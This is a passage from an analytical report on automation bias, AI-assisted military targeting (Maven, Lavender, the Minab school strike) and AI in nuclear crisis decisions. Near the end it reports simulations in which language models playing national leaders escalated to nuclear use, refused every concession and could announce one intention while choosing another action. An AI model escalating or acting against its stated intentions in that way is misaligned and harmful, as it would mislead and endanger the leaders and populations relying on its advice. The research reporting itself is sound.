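On 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea when they identified a returning F/A-18 as a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship's second missile passed just behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data links had been failing and that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was down. Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, the captain had access to better evidence. Navy investigators concluded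 that the decision was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion. Refusing to fire in all 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 would have spared both aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the other probably successful. In 1991, a single Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks after a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from stopping it.

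Caution after an accident can have the same effect. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot would have needed to stop. Hawley also warns that operators who interfere too much during a large missile attack could be overwhelmed.

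The frequency of algorithm aversion is less clear. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', far more often than automation bias. But they count any failure to switch after correct advice as aversion, and this seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. The figures therefore do not show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

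### What has reduced the errors?

Training helps most clearly when it includes real failures. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias, but doesn't eliminate it, when instructors deliberately make the automation fail instead of just warning that it might. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and now teaches operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

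Explanations have helped less. In the study of clinicians, the biased model's advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, compared with no AI, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Fixing the underlying information may be more useful than describing it. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the Gettysburg accident, but that figure does not measure how many more errors crews now catch.

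The Patriot cases offer only indirect evidence on forced delays. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing path would have given the computer new data. The standby rule did not save the F/A-18, partly because the order that ended the pause also released the weapon. A delay is therefore most likely to work if it brings in new evidence and firing afterwards requires a separate decision.

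A second reviewer may add little if both people rely on the same screen. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that someone else has checked. In related experiments, people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result, but merely following a procedure did not have the same effect.

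### From experiments to military crews

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform the task differently. The later cadet results weaken that argument, since cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Civilian figures may therefore overstate the automation bias of trained officers on this task. But the cadets were students taking a survey of about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake.

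Other differences probably made the experiments easier than real operations. About half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Stanislav Petrov might have doubted the Soviet satellites less in 1983 if he had seen them work for years.

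Operators also have to stay alert for much longer. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An experiment that shows people ten pictures in quick succession reproduces some of that panic without the boredom that precedes it. To estimate how often crews catch errors in service, a military would have to insert rare false tracks into long exercises without telling the trained crews when to expect them. It would also have to include simulated attacks and count how many the crews dismissed.

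## How closely are AI-proposed targets checked in war?

Most of the evidence on how soldiers check AI-proposed targets in wartime comes from journalists' interviews and official statements, not controlled tests. Most of it concerns Israel's war in Gaza and the 2026 US war against Iran. Both the Israeli and US militaries say that people approved the targets, but it is disputed how much those people examined first.

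### From raw data to an approved strike

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software takes a user from sensor data to a strike order.

Maven first combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models then put yellow boxes around possible targets in video and satellite images, and a person accepts or rejects each label. That check matters because Maven's accuracy at identifying objects is roughly 60%, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

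Staff can also add fixed sites, such as bases, to the target list from an intelligence database, where an analyst may have classified them years earlier. Once the user selects a target, the software ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Lawyers and commanders review the proposal before a crew launches a weapon.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person could still catch |
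|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Combines sources on one map | A record that is old or contradicts another |
| Detection | Labels objects in images | A lorry labelled as a missile launcher |
| Nomination | Helps to list and rank targets | A building that has changed its use |
| Weapon pairing | Ranks aircraft and munitions | A bomb too large for the surroundings |
| Legal review | Can draft a justification | Civilians nearby, or harm out of proportion to the military gain |
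| Approval | Presents the assembled proposal | Any earlier error, if the commander reopens the evidence |

Later reviewers add little protection if they all read the same database entry. If the entry wrongly lists a school as a barracks, a lawyer who accepts it will assess the harm of bombing a barracks. Somebody has to look at other evidence, such as a recent photograph, to discover the mistake.

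### Twenty seconds a person in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly marked people rather than places, so a photograph would not have been enough to check its output. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, April 2024) that it had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants.

According to a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for each choice. One source typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

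At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A name on the list did not always lead to an attack, so this is not an estimate of deaths. The officer's check was to confirm that the target was male, which a civilian man would pass as easily as a militant, so it could catch few of these errors. Spending two minutes on the same check would not have helped.

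According to Ynet, a military intelligence unit examined a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90% were accurate, and the army then approved extensive use of the system. A random sample is a sound way to estimate the overall error rate, but an officer can't use it to determine whether a particular name is an error.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

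Part of the conflict may come from the difference between written rules and practice, since hurried officers can reduce a required independent examination to a glance. But Abraham's sources also said that the army did not require a thorough check, and the two statements cannot both be right about the same period. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

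Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, a reviewer who compared two tools' outputs might find that they agree even though both are wrong.

### From 120 seconds to 45

The best-known figure for Maven's effect on approvals comes from one user. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson wrote that an Army targeter could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of 120.

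Suppose 5% of the proposals are wrong and the targeter catches 80% of the wrong ones. At 30 proposals an hour, an average of 0.3 errors get through every hour. At 80 an hour, 0.8 get through. To bring that back down to 0.3, the targeter would have to catch 92.5% of the errors with less than half the time for each proposal.

The comparison could also make the software look worse than it is. If the targeter used to spend 90 of the 120 seconds finding files and copying coordinates, only 30 seconds remained for judgement, and 45 seconds would be an improvement. The hourly rate doesn't show how the time was divided. But GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account of an artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

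The Army has aimed for much higher rates. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that ran much of Maven, said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS describes exercises in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. If all 20 did nothing but review targets, at 1,000 an hour, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two independent reviewers.

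### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April 2026, the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer than that because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets in advance.

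On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

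The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the military's records still classified the site as part of that base.

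The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, republished as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It describes several missed chances to correct the record:

- Walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.
- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
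- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets.
- The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the error.

Military Times notes that the school was also active on social media and had its own website. So analysts could have checked the database entry, and they had years to do it. The United States chose when to attack and how many sites to hit on the first day, unlike in a missile alert, where the missile's flight time sets the deadline. Planners wanted to move fast to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, but the building had stood in the same place for years, and the strike on it could have been delayed until there was a new photograph.

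In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though this finding does not bind any court. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

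The role of AI is less certain than the role of the old record.

| Claim about AI | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Central Command used AI tools in the campaign | Its commander has said so publicly |
| The Minab site went through Maven and emerged as a recommended first-day target | Officials involved in the unpublished investigation |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information | The same officials, who gave no clear reason for the expectation |
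| A language model influenced the choice of this site | An inference from reports that Maven contained one |
| AI independently chose to attack the school | No public evidence |
| Without AI, someone would have caught the error | An inference that nobody has tested |

Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did in the wider campaign. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding the targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

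Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame people rather than AI, because people had maintained the stale data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These statements fit the evidence about where the error began, but they don't explain why nobody stopped it. According to the Bloomberg account, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists, including assessing how targets fitted the operation's aims, from hours to minutes. Staff working more slowly might have noticed the school, or they might have copied the old classification by hand.

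Overreliance on software may be only part of the problem. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". It is unclear whether this platform was Maven or fed into it. If both accounts are accurate, some staff trusted the software to warn them, while others overrode warnings that a system had given.

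### When decision support helps and when it misleads

More than a year before the strike, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues proposed in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that commanders ask three questions about any decision support system. Most of the team worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown.

The first question is whether users know the system's scope, meaning what it is for and what it cannot do. A tool that calculates which ground a sniper could see from a given rooftop has a narrow task that engineers can test. An all-purpose language model that identifies units, analyses intelligence and sends orders to drones has so many tasks that its users will probably use it for some that nobody has tested. Moving a tool to a new place can also take it out of scope. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different.

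The second question is whether the data supports the conclusion, which depends partly on how often someone updates it. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood. It is much worse at predicting an uprising, for which there are at most a few hundred past cases and no physical laws. More data will not always remove the uncertainty, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin do not help predict the next one. The data is also less reliable when an enemy hides or deceives.

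The third question concerns how people and the machine work together. Probasco and colleagues recommend careful wording, because people are more likely to trust "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" than a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases with the same warning signs. They also warn that organisations may respond to faster software by cutting staff and demanding more decisions. Their example is Israel's targeting systems, which reportedly had extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* keeps the three questions and adds confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

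The framework fits Minab well. Staff misunderstood the scope of the software if they expected it to detect outdated records, the data was years out of date, and the organisation had increased the number of targets while cutting the staff who protect civilians. But the framework sets no limits. A commander could answer its three questions honestly and still not know how old a record may be or how many targets an hour are too many.

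### How the software could protect civilians

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says in the CSIS account that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes, including three of analysis. If software cut the collecting to seven minutes, an analyst could spend 13 minutes on analysis, more than four times as long as before, and still finish in a fifth of the original time.

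Software can also detect things that tired people miss. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never reviewed, and Manson reports that early versions of Maven detected people whom human screeners had not seen. An overlooked person might be a fighter or a child near the target. CSIS says decision-makers need to see where civilians are as well as where their own forces are, and that Maven shows this information in the same display as the weapons.

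The most persuasive example came after Minab, when Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. A small staff cannot compare thousands of old files with new images every week, but a program could, and it might have flagged the school's walls and playground. A false flag would take up a few minutes of an analyst's time, which is a small drawback if a correct one could prevent a strike on a school.

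People also make fatal mistakes when selecting targets themselves. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. A fair test would therefore compare the error rates of people working with and without the software on similar targets. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its most striking evidence is that 20 people did the work of 2,000, which measures productivity but does not show how many of the targets were wrong. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of systems used by the United States, in Ukraine and in Gaza, similarly says that greater speed and efficiency might bring humanitarian advantages.

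### How approval becomes a formality

Critics reply that militaries have tended to use the time they save to hit more targets. Cukor's analysts could have used that time to examine each target for longer, but GZERO Media reports that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. Manson concludes that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, although commanders still make the final decision.

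Reviewing more targets can lead to more mistaken strikes even if each check is as good as before. If 1% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, 100 targets a day produce one mistaken strike every ten days, while 5,000 a day produce five every day. Faster targeting adds no errors overall only if the total number of targets stays the same. Defenders can argue that it does, because a war requires a certain number of strikes, but an Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynet described constant pressure to supply more targets.

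A person who clicks through a long list may also stop looking for errors because nearly every entry is right. This fits laboratory findings on automation bias. The approving officer's name on each strike then shows who is responsible, but not whether anyone examined the evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Humans presumably had that authority at Minab too, and the school was still hit.

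The critics have a strong case against how these two militaries reportedly used the software, but a weaker one against the software itself. The same program could support ten careful reviews an hour or 80 quick ones, and commanders decide which. Their decisions would be easier to judge if militaries published how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject one, and how many approved targets later prove wrong. Only the number of wrong approvals could show whether a reviewer who almost never rejects a target has excellent software or isn't checking.

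### One tier or several?

Panwar and Shanahan both put critical decision support in a single class, Level 4. Targeting support is too varied for one class, because Maven alone produces outputs that differ greatly in how well a person can check them. The order below follows from the argument about checking, and nobody has tested it against accident rates.

| Output | Evidence for checking it | Suggested place |
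|---|---|---|
| A ranking of aircraft by distance and fuel | Known positions and simple physics | Lowest |
| A flag that a target's file is old | The file and a new image | Low, if staff do not treat the absence of a flag as clearance |
| A building proposed from a database | Recent images and public records | Middle, if someone consults them |
| A moving vehicle | Live video, for a few minutes | High |
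| A person whom software links to an armed group | Intelligence that is often indirect and may share the software's errors | Highest |

Minab doesn't fit this order neatly, because the worst reported error involved a building, which ranks in the middle. A building is easier to check than a person's loyalties, but that reduces the risk only if somebody checks. A unit that approves buildings in 45 seconds from a file of unknown age should therefore treat them as high-risk. It could return them to the middle by requiring a recent image and a reviewer with the authority and time to reject the target.

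## Does AI give leaders more or less time in a nuclear crisis?

The planners who approved the strike in Minab had years to check the building, whereas Blair estimates that a US president has about seven minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning. AI could shorten some of the steps before that decision, but leaders gain time only if they can use the minutes saved to decide.

In Blair's timeline, radar evidence of the attack arrives between minutes 10 and 15. Suppose software cuts three minutes from assessing the warning and preparing the briefing.

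| Case | Briefing ends | Time to deliberate | Choice | Radar evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline | Minute 10 | 7 minutes | Minute 17 | Arrives before the choice |
| AI saves three minutes and the deadline stays the same | Minute 7 | 10 minutes | Minute 17 | Arrives before the choice |
| AI saves three minutes and the president decides sooner | Minute 7 | 7 minutes | Minute 14 | May arrive too late |

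AI can't make the radar evidence arrive sooner, because the missiles first have to fly into the radars' view. If the president uses the minutes AI saves to act earlier, the decision may come before this evidence, which is the best check on the warning. This could happen without anyone planning it, because officers with a finished briefing have little reason to delay it, and a president who has heard it may feel that a decision is due.

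### Detecting a launch

American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track launches, and people interpret the results. Machine learning could remove more false tracks before an operator sees them. Agahi argues that this would help operators focus on credible threats, and that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can during a crisis.

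The benefit would come mostly before a warning reaches the president. American command posts held an average of about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. An AI program that resolved most such cases would leave the staff with fewer distractions when a serious warning came, but it would save the president little time.

Engineers have fairly good data for this task, because test launches and space launches show what a rocket looks like to a satellite. It is harder to rule out the dangerous mistake of discarding a real missile. If a filter keeps all 300 recorded launches in a test, engineers can be 95% confident only that it would discard fewer than about one in 100 similar launches. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 launches without a miss. Even then, a massive attack with decoys and jamming might not resemble the launches in the test.

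A leader cannot examine the satellite data personally but can ask whether an independent radar has confirmed it. In the earlier two-sensor calculation, that confirmation raised the chance of an attack from about 1% to 99%. But Agahi notes that AI may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

A program that predicted launches might look for missile trucks leaving their garages, submarines putting to sea or unusual radio traffic. It would compare these signs with normal activity and estimate the chance of an attack. A correct forecast could give leaders hours or days instead of minutes, far more than faster detection could.

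The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has asked companies for software that could do part of this work. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026 and describes a tool that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports. The tool would look for patterns that human analysts miss, including "predictive threat behaviors". The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear use, but a forecast about a nuclear-armed rival's missiles could easily reach the people who advise on nuclear decisions.

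DIU wants the tool to display new data within five seconds, and preferably two. It also wants a direct feed to automated command-and-control software, alongside the displays for human operators. Each output should come with its reasoning, its sources and a confidence score.

A confidence score is hard to interpret without past cases. When a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about 80 of 100 such days. No comparable record exists for nuclear attacks between great powers, because none has happened. DIU would favour companies that can use synthetic data, meaning artificial examples such as simulated attacks. Those examples can expose software faults, but the simulated enemy prepares for war as the designers imagined, and a real enemy might prepare differently.

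Prediction is harder to check than detection, which concerns an event that has either happened or not. Officials could verify some of the signs behind a forecast. A new photograph can show that missile trucks have left, but not whether they left for an exercise, to hide from an expected attack or to launch. Even leaders who have decided to attack could change their minds after the forecast.

Later events may not show whether a forecast was right either. If the United States raises its alert level after a forecast of attack and no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the alert may have deterred the attack. An alert can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose a program estimates a 10% chance of attack and US forces go on alert. The rival notices and disperses its missiles to protect them. The program counts the dispersal as another sign of attack and raises its estimate to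 30%.

An uncertain forecast can still be useful if leaders respond with steps they can reverse, such as collecting more intelligence or telephoning the rival. The extra hours it gives them become dangerous if they see those hours as a chance to strike first. They would be acting on a forecast that no sensor could confirm, because the event had not happened.

### Proposing a response

Ford (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI could give a president better choices in the same few minutes. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, stresses that little is publicly known about the options a president would see. His impression is that the set of planned strikes is quite limited and that staff could do little to change it during an alert.

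If the president wanted to remove the targets near a large city from one of the plans and add a missile base, staff might not be able to rework the plan and estimate the deaths before the deadline. Ford thinks a decision support system could do this, at least in general terms, so the president could apply moral judgement to the details of a strike. He accepts that the decision might still be worse than one made over several days with many advisers. But a president facing a missile warning would not have that much time or advice, so Ford compares AI with the help available now.

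Some parts of a plan rest on better data than others. Weapons tests and physics support the estimates of blast and radiation, which staff could recalculate. Hruby and Miller pointed out that conventional software can already calculate them. There is no comparable evidence on how a nuclear-armed enemy would respond to a limited nuclear strike, so nobody could verify a forecast that the enemy would then stop fighting.

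Ford himself doubts that software can manage escalation, because escalation depends on leaders' fears, values and perceptions. His argument therefore supports a tool that works out the consequences of a president's own idea much more strongly than it supports one that recommends what to do.

More options also take longer to consider. In seven minutes, a president could give three options 140 seconds each, but ten options only 42 seconds each. A strike that looks small and precise on the screen might also be easier to order, which fits McDonnell and colleagues' concern that decision support could help leaders find new ways to threaten an adversary. Planners could reduce both problems by using AI to prepare more options in peacetime, when specialists have weeks to check them. The president would then have more choice without relying on a plan generated minutes earlier.

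### How small errors can create false confidence

Saltini's objections about opaque models and scarce data apply to all of these functions. Shanahan's 2025 article adds a concern about the links between systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, not counting conventional systems that can influence nuclear decisions.

Shanahan warns that an error in one model could spread to others, and that several models together could behave in ways nobody designed. If a recommendation depends on 20 AI outputs that are each correct 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%. Most such errors would probably be minor. False agreement is a more serious problem, as when officers at three command posts saw the same simulated attack in 1979. If three programs use the same mistaken summary from one language model, a leader may see three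 reports that agree.

The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026, which Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN, shows how hard it can be to see where an error began. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence:

1. An analyst entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot.
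2. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers normally trust.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

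The officials could take a closer look because they controlled when the operation began. They would have had much less freedom to do so if the report had been about missiles in flight.

Months before the incident, Shanahan had proposed requiring anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options to disclose it. A similar rule for the ship report would have given readers a reason to ask for the original evidence, although it would not have corrected the mistake by itself. Shanahan also recommends exercises and war games, but doubts that any simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

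Shanahan acknowledges that AI could improve early warning, but he thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. Linked AI errors could cause a nuclear alert, but there is no public record of this happening, so it is unclear how likely it is.

### What the nuclear powers are doing

In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, promised Congress that AI would speed up decisions. This could mean more time for the president or an earlier launch order, and the part of his statement that Shanahan quotes does not specify which.

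Scharre and Depp (2026), two American specialists in military AI, judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working to protect NC3 from cyberattacks, but it was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That focus lowers the immediate risk inside NC3, though intelligence analysis and planning can shape what a president hears during a nuclear crisis.

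Specialists disagree about how far AI has been integrated into NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, although he considered indirect use almost certain. Saltini and colleagues think integration has probably begun. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI.

China may be shortening its own decision time for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Pentagon says China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, a form of launch on warning. Kimball considers the claim not fully confirmed, but China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which suggests that it could fire many of its silo-based missiles rapidly. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, according to Stanciuc. Lin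 thinks missiles in fixed silos make a false warning more dangerous.

World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了* describes the Chinese military researchers' 90-second forecast as a hypothetical scenario and adds that China's missile force closely follows what US Strategic Command does. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in 2026 two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI could amplify false data. Specialists in both countries have therefore identified some of the same problems, even if each side worries most about the other's systems.

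There is little public evidence about Russian AI in early warning or decision support. Russia's best-known automated nuclear system is Perimeter, a Soviet-era retaliation system that Ford believes is still in service. It is much older than today's machine learning, so it is weak evidence of what Russia is building now.

### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 simulation that Saltini cites, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders. The results were an early warning about using language models as advisers, but the models tested are now several generations old.

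Payne (2026), of King's College London, ran a longer simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have also overtaken these three. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

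The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale that reached 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. The table shows how often each model reached each of four thresholds.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
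|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that in 95% of games, at least one model crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. This does not mean that 95% of games ended in all-out nuclear war. The figure may even overstate tactical use. A threat of strategic strikes scores higher on the scale than a limited nuclear attack, so a model that made the threat without using tactical weapons would apparently still count as having crossed the tactical threshold.

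All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. The median of its highest scores was 175, close to nuclear signalling, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, where it crossed the tactical threshold every time. Its share of wins against other models rose from 0% to 75%. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both kinds of game. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was under time pressure.

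The deadlines limited the number of turns, after which a losing position became final. They did not force the models to think faster, so the result is evidence about how a model responds to a last chance, not to being rushed. A missile warning can give a leader a similar last chance, because missiles left in their silos may not survive. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he could not fully separate the two effects.

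The rules probably also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made the models less likely to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But a human player who understood the scoring might also have refused to concede, and Payne did not test people in the same game.

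The games are even less direct evidence about advice. A model that plays a leader chooses the action itself, whereas an adviser's influence depends on what the leader asks and whether anyone else objects. Payne describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive and were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed. Comparing models with people, however, doesn't show how a model's advice changes a person's decision.

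Researchers could measure this by putting experienced officials through the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice. Some of the advice should be deliberately bad, as in the experiments on automation bias. Researchers should also give the model the same facts with and without a deadline, because Payne's results suggest that a model that advises caution in one case may not in the other.

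### How conventional AI could start a nuclear crisis

Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war than inside NC3. Leaders of nuclear powers at war with each other have to fight effectively while avoiding nuclear escalation, and some targets matter for both aims. An AI system trained to win a conventional battle might recommend destroying a command post because it directs enemy aircraft. If the same post also controls nuclear forces, the enemy could conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning, or that it had to use its nuclear weapons before losing control of them.

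Faster targeting makes it easier to overlook a target's nuclear role. US forces reached a pace of 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that pace in a war with a nuclear power, ten strikes a day would affect nuclear forces if only 1% of the targets had a nuclear role. A targeter who spends 45 seconds on each proposal might check for civilians but not for whether a radar or command post is also connected to nuclear forces.

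The commitment to human control is also looser for conventional weapons. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States affirms "human control" in nuclear decisions but refers to "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. An officer could meet both standards and still approve a conventional strike that provokes a nuclear response.

According to Ford, the three largest nuclear powers have all considered answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 guidance allows this if the attack critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory. China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but Ford distrusts that promise, partly because 2004 guidance for China's missile forces contemplated "nuclear coercion" if a conventional war was going very badly.

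Chinese experts have long feared conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites a 2018 article in which Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University warned that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. The newer fear that AI will expose mobile missiles adds to this one.

Submarines present a similar problem. They are the most reliable part of the American deterrent because rivals can't find them in the deep ocean. Shanahan warns that AI that can find them could make a state doubt that it could retaliate, which would strengthen the incentive to strike first. Ford adds that Russia and China might be affected sooner, because their missile submarines patrol smaller, protected areas near home that would be quicker to search.

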